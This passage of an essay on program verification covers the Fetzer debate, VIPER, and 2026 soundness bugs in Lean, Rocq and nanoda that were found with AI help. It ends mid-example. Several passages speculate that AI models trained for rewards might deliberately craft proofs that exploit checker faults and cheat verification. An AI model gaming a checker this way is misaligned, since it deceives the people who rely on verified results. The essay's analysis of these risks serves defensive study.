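In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, also in the *Communications of the ACM*. He thought De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In his view, most proofs in mathematics journals are sketches, and the social process only decides which are sketches of real formal proofs. He objected instead that a proof is the wrong kind of reason to believe something about a physical machine.

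His target was a sentence by Tony Hoare, whose rules turn claims about programs into claims about numbers. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be found from its text by pure deduction. Barwise's account of Fetzer's argument comes to this:

1. Proofs can give certainty about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
2. A program that a machine can execute is part of a complicated causal system.
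3. We know how such systems behave only through experience, which always leaves some uncertainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what happens when a machine runs a program.

For the tank, we can show by arithmetic that 95 + 5 = 100, but not that the pump delivers 5 litres when the controller commands it to.

Many readers were furious. According to Barwise, some letters accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the subject, others accused the editor of irresponsibility, and one writer thought Fetzer had not gone nearly far enough.

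### Verification as applied mathematics

The more useful replies, several of which Barwise reports, accepted much of the argument but disputed its importance. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young wrote that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They said that denying any useful relation between the two would also make physical science impossible. They thought verification should aim for accurate prediction rather than certainty.

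John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor invited to comment, criticised both sides. They said that verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused the reason a program runs correctly with a reason for *believing* that it will. A proof is a reason for believing it. It rules out certain kinds of error, but experience could still refute the claim that the program will run correctly.

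Barwise thought these replies gave up too much by treating verification as a physical science. He classed it as applied mathematics, in which people prove theorems about a model and use them to reason about the thing modelled. The conclusion always depends on how well the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. This is true of every use of mathematics, yet engineers still use mathematics to build bridges that stand. Barwise thought computers were easier to model than most things, since people design them and know how programs cause them to act.

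Barwise blamed much of the quarrel on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is forgetting the difference between a thing and its mathematical model. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, gave him an unexpected example in a letter pointing out that Barwise and Fetzer had both dropped the words "in any given environment" from Hoare's sentence. Barwise admitted the omission, but replied that the missing words have two meanings. If the environment is the actual room with the actual computer in it, Fetzer is right and Hoare is wrong. If it is a mathematical description of the room, Hoare's claim can be true, but its usefulness depends on how well the description fits the room.

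In *Program and Code*, Hähnle uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. He says Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code, but wrongly inferred that nobody can verify programs. He adds that a program has no fixed meaning until someone chooses one. His example is a Java procedure that takes a number and returns the next one. With ordinary whole numbers, the claim "the output is the input plus 1" is a theorem. But Java's standard integers stop at 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that gives −2,147,483,648. Most verification tools let the user assume ordinary whole numbers, because proofs about Java's integers are much harder. That assumption would be harmless for a tank whose levels stay below 105 litres, but it could be disastrous for a counter that runs for years.

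Hähnle thinks the gap between program and code is small, partly because compilers are robust and hardware corrects many of its own errors. I accept that for most purposes, but both reasons are empirical claims, and Fetzer said that a conclusion about a running machine needs such claims.

In his 2025 blog post *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson notes that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has dramatic effects in the real world. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks theorems are useless outside mathematics, but physicists trust that theorem because they have tested the theory behind it. Paulson himself says that Fetzer's argument works only against people who want verification to replace testing entirely.

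As Lamport admitted, some people talked as if verification could make programs perfect, but many practitioners did not. Boyer and Moore made no such claim in *Program Verification*, an article from the 1980s that defined the subject as the use of formal, mathematical techniques to debug software and its specifications.

By 1990 Fetzer and some of his opponents found little to disagree about. In a newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, Fetzer (1990) denied that proofs give an absolute guarantee of how a program performs, but accepted that they give relative, inconclusive evidence and should be one method of assessment among several. Charles Martin, who had been arguing with him, replied that he disagreed with effectively none of it. Fetzer also protested, citing page numbers, that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

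Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, objected that *nothing* gives an absolute guarantee, including testing, so it was odd to hold this against proofs in particular. His example was a radiation machine that had caused some deaths because, he had heard, it gave patients too much power. He would have put a check in the one subroutine that turned on the power, and then he would *know* that the program never commanded a fatal amount.

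Leveson, who had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the Therac-25, wrote back that Johnson had the facts wrong. The machine had released the correct amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced what reached the patient. Johnson's check would therefore have approved the beam. Proving his safety property would not have saved the patients, because it covered only the radiation leaving the source.

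### Ladkin's trivial specification

Ladkin had opened the mailing-list discussion with a much shorter refutation of Fetzer, a day before reconsidering De Millo and colleagues there. Verification, Ladkin wrote, compares a program with a specification, and Fetzer had left specifications out. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one inference. Ladkin concluded that verification is possible, since this works for a real program on real hardware.

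The steel tank with the bad sensor satisfies the specification "if the tank overflows, it overflows", and we can know this without inspecting anything. So if Fetzer meant that no proof can ever establish that a physical system meets a specification, Ladkin has refuted him. The usual reply that the proof concerns only a model does not help, because a logical truth holds of the steel tank as well as of the equations.

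But the example works only because the specification excludes nothing. Suppose instead that a specification S forbids something the machine could do without logical contradiction, such as spilling water.

1. Suppose that we could derive "this machine satisfies S" from logic and mathematics alone, given a consistent description of the possible behaviours.
2. The conclusion would then hold whatever the machine happened to do.
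3. In particular, it would hold if the machine spilled water.
4. But S forbids spilling, so the conclusion would be false in that case.

Any proof that a real machine satisfies S therefore needs a premise about how the machine behaves, and that premise has to come from experience. This applies to every safety property worth proving, since a useful safety property must forbid some bad event. Fetzer's point holds for all specifications except trivial ones. It is also compatible with proofs of conditional claims, such as the tank's theorem, which need no inspection until someone wants to assert the conclusion without the condition.

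Ladkin said that dependability also requires checking that the specification is correct, and he did not claim that his example made systems safe. A check would quickly show that the example's specification, "if the tank overflows, it overflows", is true of any system and so does not rule out an overflow.

### VIPER

While philosophers were arguing about Fetzer, engineers had a practical case in the VIPER microprocessor, a British chip intended for safety-critical uses. Avra Cohn, a colleague of Paulson's, worked on a proof of its design. According to Paulson's *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, she came to feel that her proof was being oversold, and in 1989 she published a critique of claims that exaggerated what the proof covered.

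The proof did not go down to the lowest level of the design, and it did not cover the initialisation phase at all. A similar omission in the tank's proof would be to show that every step keeps the level at or below 100, but not that the level starts there. If the installers deliver the tank with 103 litres in it, the proof about the steps does not apply.

Cohn concluded that hardware verification relates two abstractions, which is close to what Smith had said about programs. Extending her proof to the lowest level of the design would still not have verified the physical chip. Paulson points out that the hardware model treats silicon as perfectly digital, so it leaves out slow gates and overheating. Someone could refine the model, even down to particle physics, but the proof would still be about a model.

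Partial proofs are still useful, although many people see verification as all or nothing. Paulson compares this view to climbing Everest, where stopping just below the summit counts as failure. A proof that covers a chip's instructions but not its initialisation is worth having if people know which part it covers. The team behind the verified kernel seL4 publishes its assumptions, which include the hardware, the boot code and the assembly code.

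The affair also supports De Millo and colleagues in a way they might not have expected. The problem with VIPER's proof was that people described the theorem as stronger than it was, not that the proof contained a bad inference that more readers would have caught. It took someone who knew the proof well to correct them in public. A proof checker could not have done this, because it checks a derivation against a theorem, not what people later say about the theorem.

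## Tests of the programs that check proofs

In 2026 several people tried to make proof checkers accept falsehoods, mostly with help from AI models. They succeeded against Rocq, Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs.

### What one proof of False does

In Lean and Rocq, False is a proposition that has no proof and from which any sentence follows, so it plays the same role as 0 = 1. Suppose a supplier of tank controllers knows how to make the buyer's checker accept a proof of False. She can then add one line to that proof and submit it as a proof of Safe(C₀), where C₀ is the controller that runs the pump at every step. She can do the same for any other controller. Acceptance by the checker then no longer distinguishes safe controllers from unsafe ones, and no certificate from that checker is evidence of safety until somebody rules out that it depends on the fault.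 The consistency of the theory does not help the buyer, because the supplier's file contains no derivation in that theory.

Ruling out a known fault is usually easy. A valid derivation remains valid when someone finds a bug in the program that checked it, so the buyer can install the repaired checker and run it on the same file. If the file passes, the only remaining concern is faults that nobody has found yet.

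### How much belongs in the kernel

The main advantage of Milner's small kernel is that people can search it for faults. HOL Light's kernel does not need to store a proof after carrying out the steps. Lean and Rocq store each proof as an expression called a *proof term*, so that a different program can check it later.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that proof terms have made checkers less sound, because systems that use proof terms also put too much into the kernel. His main example is the *inductive type*, a type defined by the ways of building its members. The levels the tank can reach are a simple case. The starting level is reachable, any level the controller can produce from a reachable level is reachable, and no other level is.

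In set theory or higher-order logic, we can construct the set of reachable levels from more basic axioms. It consists of the levels that belong to every set containing the starting level and closed under the controller's steps. The levels that satisfy an invariant form one of those sets, so they include every reachable level. This gives us the induction principle behind the tank's safety proof. All of this happens outside the kernel, which rejects the result if the user makes a mistake.

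When a user declares a type in Lean, the kernel generates its induction rule, so a mistake in the kernel code that handles declarations can let a false rule into the system. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to people who care most about soundness. He adds that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the system he works on.

### Stérin's search in March

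In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, search for proofs of False using tips from experts. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel.

This fits Paulson's view that large kernels are risky, since he traces several earlier Rocq bugs to Rocq's built-in treatment of recursive functions and pattern matching. But the zero for Lean was not good evidence that its kernel had no faults. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, a page that records how different kernels handle one false proof, shows that the official kernel already accepted that proof in version 4.28.0. That version came several releases before the summer's fixes, so the fault was probably there when Stérin's search missed it. Stronger models found this fault and others within months.

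### Lean's fixes from July to September

A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to define notation and automate proofs, but a malicious one running in the same process as the kernel can tamper with the kernel's memory. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might be malicious. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet on Lean's reliability, explains how it works. Comparator processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the finished statements and proofs as plain data, and compares them with a trusted file that states the theorem. The kernel then checks the data without running any code from the untrusted file.

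Patrick Hulin found the first fault of the summer with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The fault did not get past comparator, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), to exploit it an attacker had to run a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's own process, where she already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a co-author of Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.

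In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, posted on 1 August, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel left part of a declaration unchecked when it handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. Lean's ordinary front end catches the error, so an attacker needs a metaprogram to send the declaration straight to the kernel. Once built, however, the declaration also works as plain data. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore warned that the exploit worked even through comparator.

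Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly. If the kernel depended on other software to filter its input, people would have to trust that software too, so he wants the kernel to reject bad declarations by itself.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. His findings led to six changes in the August release. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three as fixes for soundness faults and one as a fix for a possible fault. Only one of the six faults got past comparator, and nanoda caught all six.

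On 21 August the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Selsam had reported them with the help of OpenAI's internal models. The first was a cache that made the kernel's results depend on the order of earlier queries. The second was a faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition. After correcting that test, the developers found and corrected a copy of it elsewhere in the kernel. In the third, a counter in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for compiled programs, could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory.

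The table lists the soundness faults by release.

| Fixed in | Found by | What an attacker needed | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | A program in the kernel's process | Not reported |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Kumar, with AI assistance | A crafted declaration, which also worked as plain data | Lean4Lean shared the fault; an outdated nanoda accepted the proof because of a different one |
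| 4.33.0, 10 August (three faults) | Selsam, with AI | Crafted declarations; one fault also affected comparator | nanoda caught all three |
| 4.33.1, 21 August: cache | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Crafted input | nanoda caught both exploits |
| 4.33.1: test for propositions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Crafted input | nanoda accepted the false proof; developers believe Lean4Lean lacks the fault |
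| 4.33.1: runtime counter | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Crafted input and a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were safe |

The September release, 4.34.0, included the three August fixes and further defensive checks. For example, the kernel now checks the induction rules it generates. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three August faults required deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone checking proofs from strangers, but a mathematician who checks only her own work is unlikely to encounter them.

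### A false proof that was not the kernel's fault

In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fitted in a screenshot. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's proof of it is very long.

The Trail of Bits post *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and a faster compiled version. For certain extreme inputs, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled version gave the whole original, so a user who relied on both could derive a contradiction. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed it.

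The kernel had followed its rules correctly. Lean lets a user prove a claim by running compiled code, but it then records an extra axiom, which amounts to assuming that the compiled code gave the right answer. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and for the Fermat "proof" it lists the three standard ones and a fourth that names the compiler. The trick needed the fourth. A buyer can therefore protect herself from this kind of fault by reading the list, but that would not have worked for the Collatz "disproof", where the fault was in the kernel.

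### Whether a second kernel catches every fault

In March de Moura claimed that an independent kernel had caught every bug in Lean's kernel. The Collatz file also got past an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, but only because nanoda had a bug of its own. Lean's kernel never checked one expression in the file, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that same expression. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that his AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

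De Moura concluded that independent checking still worked if users kept both programs up to date, since the false proof had needed a different fault in each program. This defence failed three weeks later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions, so the March claim is no longer true, even for users of current versions.

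Paulson had made nearly the opposite claim on 30 July. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he compared storing proofs to always towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. The faults Selsam found are a partial answer, because a user who also ran nanoda would have been safe from most of them. But the developers credit the discovery to Selsam's AI-assisted searches, not to a disagreement between kernels over somebody's proof, so nanoda has so far been more useful for protecting users from faults than for revealing them.

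A weaker version of de Moura's claim has survived. Each false proof that got past both programs is rejected by at least one current kernel, or the developers believe it is. This is a good reason to run several kernels, but the evidence covers only false proofs that somebody has exposed. If every kernel accepted a false proof, people might believe the theorem.

It is a mistake to estimate the risk that two kernels wrongly accept the same file by multiplying their error rates. If each wrongly accepted one file in a thousand, the product would be one in a million, but that figure assumes independent errors and randomly chosen files. An attacker looks for a file that works against both kernels, and the kernels' errors may not be independent. Lean4Lean's code for inductive types, for example, is a port of the official kernel's code, which is why it had the Collatz fault too.

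### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena runs many kernels on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs and publishes the verdicts. Lean's developers have added the Collatz exploit to the collection, so a kernel that makes the same mistake will fail a public test.

The false proof that version 4.28.0 accepted is another of these tests. Of the 18 programs listed for it, 14 rejected the proof, one crashed and one declined to give a result. The two that accepted it were the old official kernel and a program called "parse-only", whose name suggests that it reads the file without checking the proof.

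The Arena also needs valid proofs, because a program that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the invalid ones. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* gives the results for an experimental kernel adapted from nanoda. The kernel accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones, but its developers say it is not for production use. Their caution is justified, because the invalid proofs mostly test for known mistakes, and official kernels also passed the tests of their time. The Arena can show that a kernel is unsound, but showing that it accepts nothing false would require a proof.

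### Kernels with a proof of their own

Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean project aims to prove that a kernel written in Lean follows a formal description of Lean's theory. The project includes the description, the kernel and a partial proof. In August the proof did not yet cover inductive types, which is where the Collatz fault was. De Moura thinks that anyone who tried to complete that part would have found the fault. This is plausible, because the missing check would have left a step that nobody could prove. But until the proof covers inductive types, the part of the kernel where verification would have helped most remains unverified.

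Lean's developers have since finished a proof for a different kernel, con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and its proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, set theory contains a structure in which they are all true. No structure makes False true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False. Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes con-leche, nanoda and Lean4Lean, and one command checks a user's work with all three.

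Con-leche's theorem leaves four things unproved.

- It assumes that the set theory is consistent, as any such proof must by Gödel's second theorem.
- Lean's official kernel checked the proof. If a fault in that kernel let through a false step, con-leche might be unsound after all. An honest proof is unlikely to contain such a step by accident, and users can recheck it with nanoda.
- The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a compiler turns this into machine code, which then runs on Lean's runtime. The August fault with the counter was in the runtime, so a proof about the source code would not have excluded it.
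- The hardware has to carry out the instructions correctly.

To guard against bugs in the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool for verifying Rust code to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both would have the same bug. Like the argument for running nanoda, this one relies on independence between the programs. But the two kernels share a proved algorithm, so any error they had in common would have to come from outside it.

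Library size is another limit. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds using eight threads. People are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale that far. At that size, users might have to rely on the official kernel alone.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

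In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. Roughly 325 of them (about 45%) came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) from the Xena Project, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three manuscripts because of a sign error; none of the three had Lean code. The Xena Project argues that Lean code still has some value despite the kernel faults, but does not guarantee that a manuscript is correct.

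The faults are a reason to recheck the Lean proofs, but so far they give no reason to think that any of the proofs is false. Someone trying to write a valid proof would be very unlikely to exploit one of these faults by accident. But an AI model might do so on purpose if its training rewarded it for getting proofs past a checker, and OpenAI's internal models had produced working exploits in August. The proofs in the manuscripts should therefore be checked as if they came from an untrusted source, using comparator and several current kernels. Con-leche and the other added kernels became part of Lean's official release shortly after OpenAI published the manuscripts, which makes this easier. According to the Xena Project, nobody had done the necessary tests systematically as of 12 November.

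Running several kernels answers only one of the questions a reader should ask. *The Footprint Moved*, an article on a small website called Artificial Wasteland, lists the four questions in the Xena Project's post: whether the Lean theorem matches the paper's claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof.

The Artificial Wasteland article applied these questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, 4.36.0, and thirteen of the site's descriptions overstated what the files proved. Eight theorems also now depended on the axiom of choice, which the site had not mentioned. This was harmless, because a change in Lean's library had altered how the theorems were proved but not what was proved. The sample is small and the site audited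 itself, so these figures can't be applied to OpenAI's manuscripts. They do show how often a correct proof can have an inaccurate description, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

The same problem arose with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that members of the Lean community had checked the proof, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, with checkers they had built themselves. The proof passed, but mathematicians were still arguing about whether the theorem answered the original question, which no kernel can settle.

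For any of the roughly 325 manuscripts, someone has to compare the Lean theorem with the claim in the paper, because "some Lean code" might prove the main result or only a lemma. They also have to check the definitions, since a theorem about "safe" controllers is of little use if the file defines every controller as safe.

### A bet on the next false proof

The post on Lean soundness bugs records a $256 bet between Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematics library. Max bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw could be an exploit or a subtly wrong statement.

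Max mainly argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, keeps producing models that cheat. He suspects that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have turned up this way. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks people who become suspicious can find the trick quickly. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes out the bad declaration from the Collatz file as ordinary source code. A user could run that test automatically on every declaration in a file.

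Thomas has the better argument for short files and for the kinds of exploits people have seen. He admits he is more worried about a small exploit inside a very large proof, since language models can produce 100 million lines of code. His analysis also barely covers wrong statements, which would count as a win for Max.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. The article argues that such a result can be trusted because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is usually true, but the false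 proof that nanoda also accepted in August is an exception. Nobody can read all 17 million lines to look for another such case, so confidence in the proof depends heavily on how many different kernels have checked it and how hard people have tried to make them accept false proofs.

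## Errors found in systems that had been proved correct

A system can fail even if every proof-checking kernel accepts its proof, because the specification may leave something out or the model may not match the machine. Several groups have searched for faults in proved software, usually by running it on huge numbers of inputs or by reading the code around the proved part. They found many, almost all outside the code that the proofs covered.

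### Random tests of C compilers

An error in a compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of tests with Csmith, a tool the team built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the program's variables. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. With three or more compilers, the testers could suspect those in the minority.

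This method works only if each program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 situations, such as signed integer overflow, after which a compiler may do anything, and another 52 in which it may choose between several options. Csmith analyses each program while writing it and adds checks, so that none of these situations can affect the output.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs that the developers had not known about. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 mistranslated a function that checked whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

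One of the compilers Yang and colleagues tested with Csmith was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. The proof did not cover the whole compiler, and they found bugs in the unproved parts that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the middle end, the part that optimises programs, of all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of trying.

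Csmith's results are unusually good evidence for verification, because the same tool tested both the verified compiler CompCert and unverified compilers such as GCC. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, since GCC attempts many more optimisations than CompCert and so has more places for bugs. Csmith's programs also contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests could not reveal faults in how CompCert handles those.

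### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system consists of several computers that cooperate by sending messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers, gave clients wrong results or invalidated the guarantees of the proofs. They arose because the verified components relied on many kinds of assumptions that did not hold. Jones (2017) quotes the study's summary in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety.

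MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists what a verified system relies on without proof. The operating system has to send its messages, people have to use the verification tools correctly, and the specification has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a verified server's proof assumes that the operating system always sends messages whole. If the operating system cuts a long message short, the client gets a wrong answer even though the server did exactly what its theorem requires.

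The notes give "at most once" as an example of something a specification might or might not guarantee. Suppose a tank's operator sends the command "add 5 litres" over a network, gets no reply and sends it again. If both messages arrive, a server that carries out both adds 10 litres. A specification that the server must carry out every command it receives would require it to add all 10.

The counts in both studies are from software versions that are now many years old. It is still useful to know where testers found the faults, because later projects have had trouble in the same places.

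### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4 is a verified kernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps running programs apart. Its main proof, completed in 2009, shows that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways that an abstract specification allows. The specification does not allow the kernel to crash or write outside its own memory, so the C code never does either as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Further proofs show that the specification enforces limits on which programs can change or read which data.

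The seL4 team's published assumption about the boot code resembles the gap in VIPER's proof. The team proved that the kernel's operations preserve an invariant, but assumed that the invariant is true once the boot code has run.

Yang and colleagues noted in 2011 that an incorrect C compiler could undermine seL4's proof, which covered the C code but not the machine code that runs. The seL4 team later proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code for some processors, so the proof for those processors no longer depends on the compiler being correct. This is a good way to handle an assumption about software, but it cannot work for the hardware.

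The proofs also cover only the kernel. If a tank's controller runs on seL4, the kernel can prevent a faulty display program from overwriting the controller's memory, but it can't prevent the controller from running the pump for too long.

### lean-zip

Programs use the library zlib to compress files. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems states that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. Lean (2026) now shows a version in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers any data up to that size.

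The theorem is useful, but it covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor. It does not restrict what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file from elsewhere. It would also be true of a "compressor" that simply copied its input, though lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) describes testing lean-zip in April with a Claude agent. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up if it saw that the code had a proof. The agent ran 16 fuzzers (programs that feed software random or deliberately odd input) for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found two faults in 105,823,818 runs.

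One error was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the actual file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

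The other error was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps around to zero at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then lets the program read a file of any length into that space, which overwrites whatever lies next to it in memory. When Gopinathan wrote, the fault was in every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

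A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this fault too, because lean-zip passed the stated size to the runtime without checking it. If someone had specified and proved that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, no ZIP file could have triggered either fault, though the runtime would still have had its bug.

Gopinathan found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code and credits verification for this remarkably robust result. The proofs may deserve less credit than he gives them, because his tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language rules prevent most memory errors even in programs without proofs. The agent, which had no information about the proofs, attributed the good result to Lean's type system. An unproved Lean version of zlib might have done nearly as well in this test. The theorem adds a guarantee that the output is right, which a search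 for crashes hardly tests.

The theorem is still true, although the title of Gopinathan's post suggests that the proof failed. But someone who opens a stranger's archive depends on the archive reader and the runtime as much as on the proved code. This is easy to forget when a whole package is labelled "verified". Even Gopinathan, who knew exactly where the proofs stopped, describes the code he tested as purely verified before explaining that the archive reader had no theorems.

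### A tank alarm that cannot go off

A proof can also cover the whole program and still use the wrong arithmetic. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examines programs for small industrial controllers, which repeatedly read their sensors, compute and set their outputs. In its first example, a sensor reports the level in a tank as a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies this by 100 and divides by 1,023 to get a percentage. An alarm should sound at 80% or more, which means readings of 819 and above.

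They checked the program with ESBMC, a model checker. With 32-bit integers, ESBMC proved that the alarm always sounds when it should. But the cheaper Arduino boards use 16-bit integers, which only go up to 32,767. With that limit in the model, ESBMC found a violation at a reading of 898:

1. The tank is about 88% full, so the alarm should sound.
2. The program computes 898 × 100 = 89,800, which is too large for a 16-bit integer.
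3. The result wraps around to 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264.
4. Dividing by 1,023 gives 23, so the program takes the tank to be 23% full and the alarm stays silent.

The largest 16-bit integer divided by 1,023 is 32, so the computed percentage always stays well below 80 and the alarm can never sound. Filling the tank once with the real board attached would have revealed this fault, which the 32-bit proof missed. This supports Paulson's view that proof does not replace testing.

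Dantas and colleagues wrote this example themselves, so it does not show how common the fault is. They also checked 123 real programs from two public collections. With only the integer size set to 16 bits, ESBMC reported possible overflows in 54 of the programs, but all 54 reports were false alarms. In one, ESBMC reported that subtracting 5 from an input would overflow if the input were −32,764, a value that no sensor on these boards can produce.

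They then had ESBMC assume that every whole-number input lies between 0 and 1,023. The 32 programs it had already proved free of overflow remained proved, and all 54 false alarms disappeared. ESBMC's verdict on those 54 programs became "unknown", as it already was for 37 others. ESBMC uses a version of the invariant method called k-induction, which tries to prove that a condition holds in the next cycle, assuming that it held in the last k cycles. Proofs by k-induction often fail when a program carries information from one cycle to the next.

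None of the 123 programs had a real overflow caused by short integers, and Dantas and colleagues say the problem is rare in the code they examined. It arises when a program multiplies a sensor reading by a large number, but most of these programs only switch things on and off, count or compare. The team did not run any of the programs on real boards.

The limit from 0 to 1,023 is a premise too. It is right for an input wired to a 10-bit sensor, but Dantas and colleagues applied it to every whole-number input. If one of those inputs came from a more precise sensor or a message from another computer, the limit would be false, and ESBMC could overlook a real overflow caused by a value outside that range.

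### An unsafe car with a proof of safety

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, show how a reasonable assumption can do this. They model a car that must stop before any obstacle in its lane. One component, the nominal controller, requests an acceleration. A safety controller either passes on the request or brakes hard. The model repeats four actions:

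1. The surroundings place an obstacle somewhere ahead. The model assumes that the car still has room to stop, because no controller could cope with an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car.
2. The nominal controller requests an acceleration.
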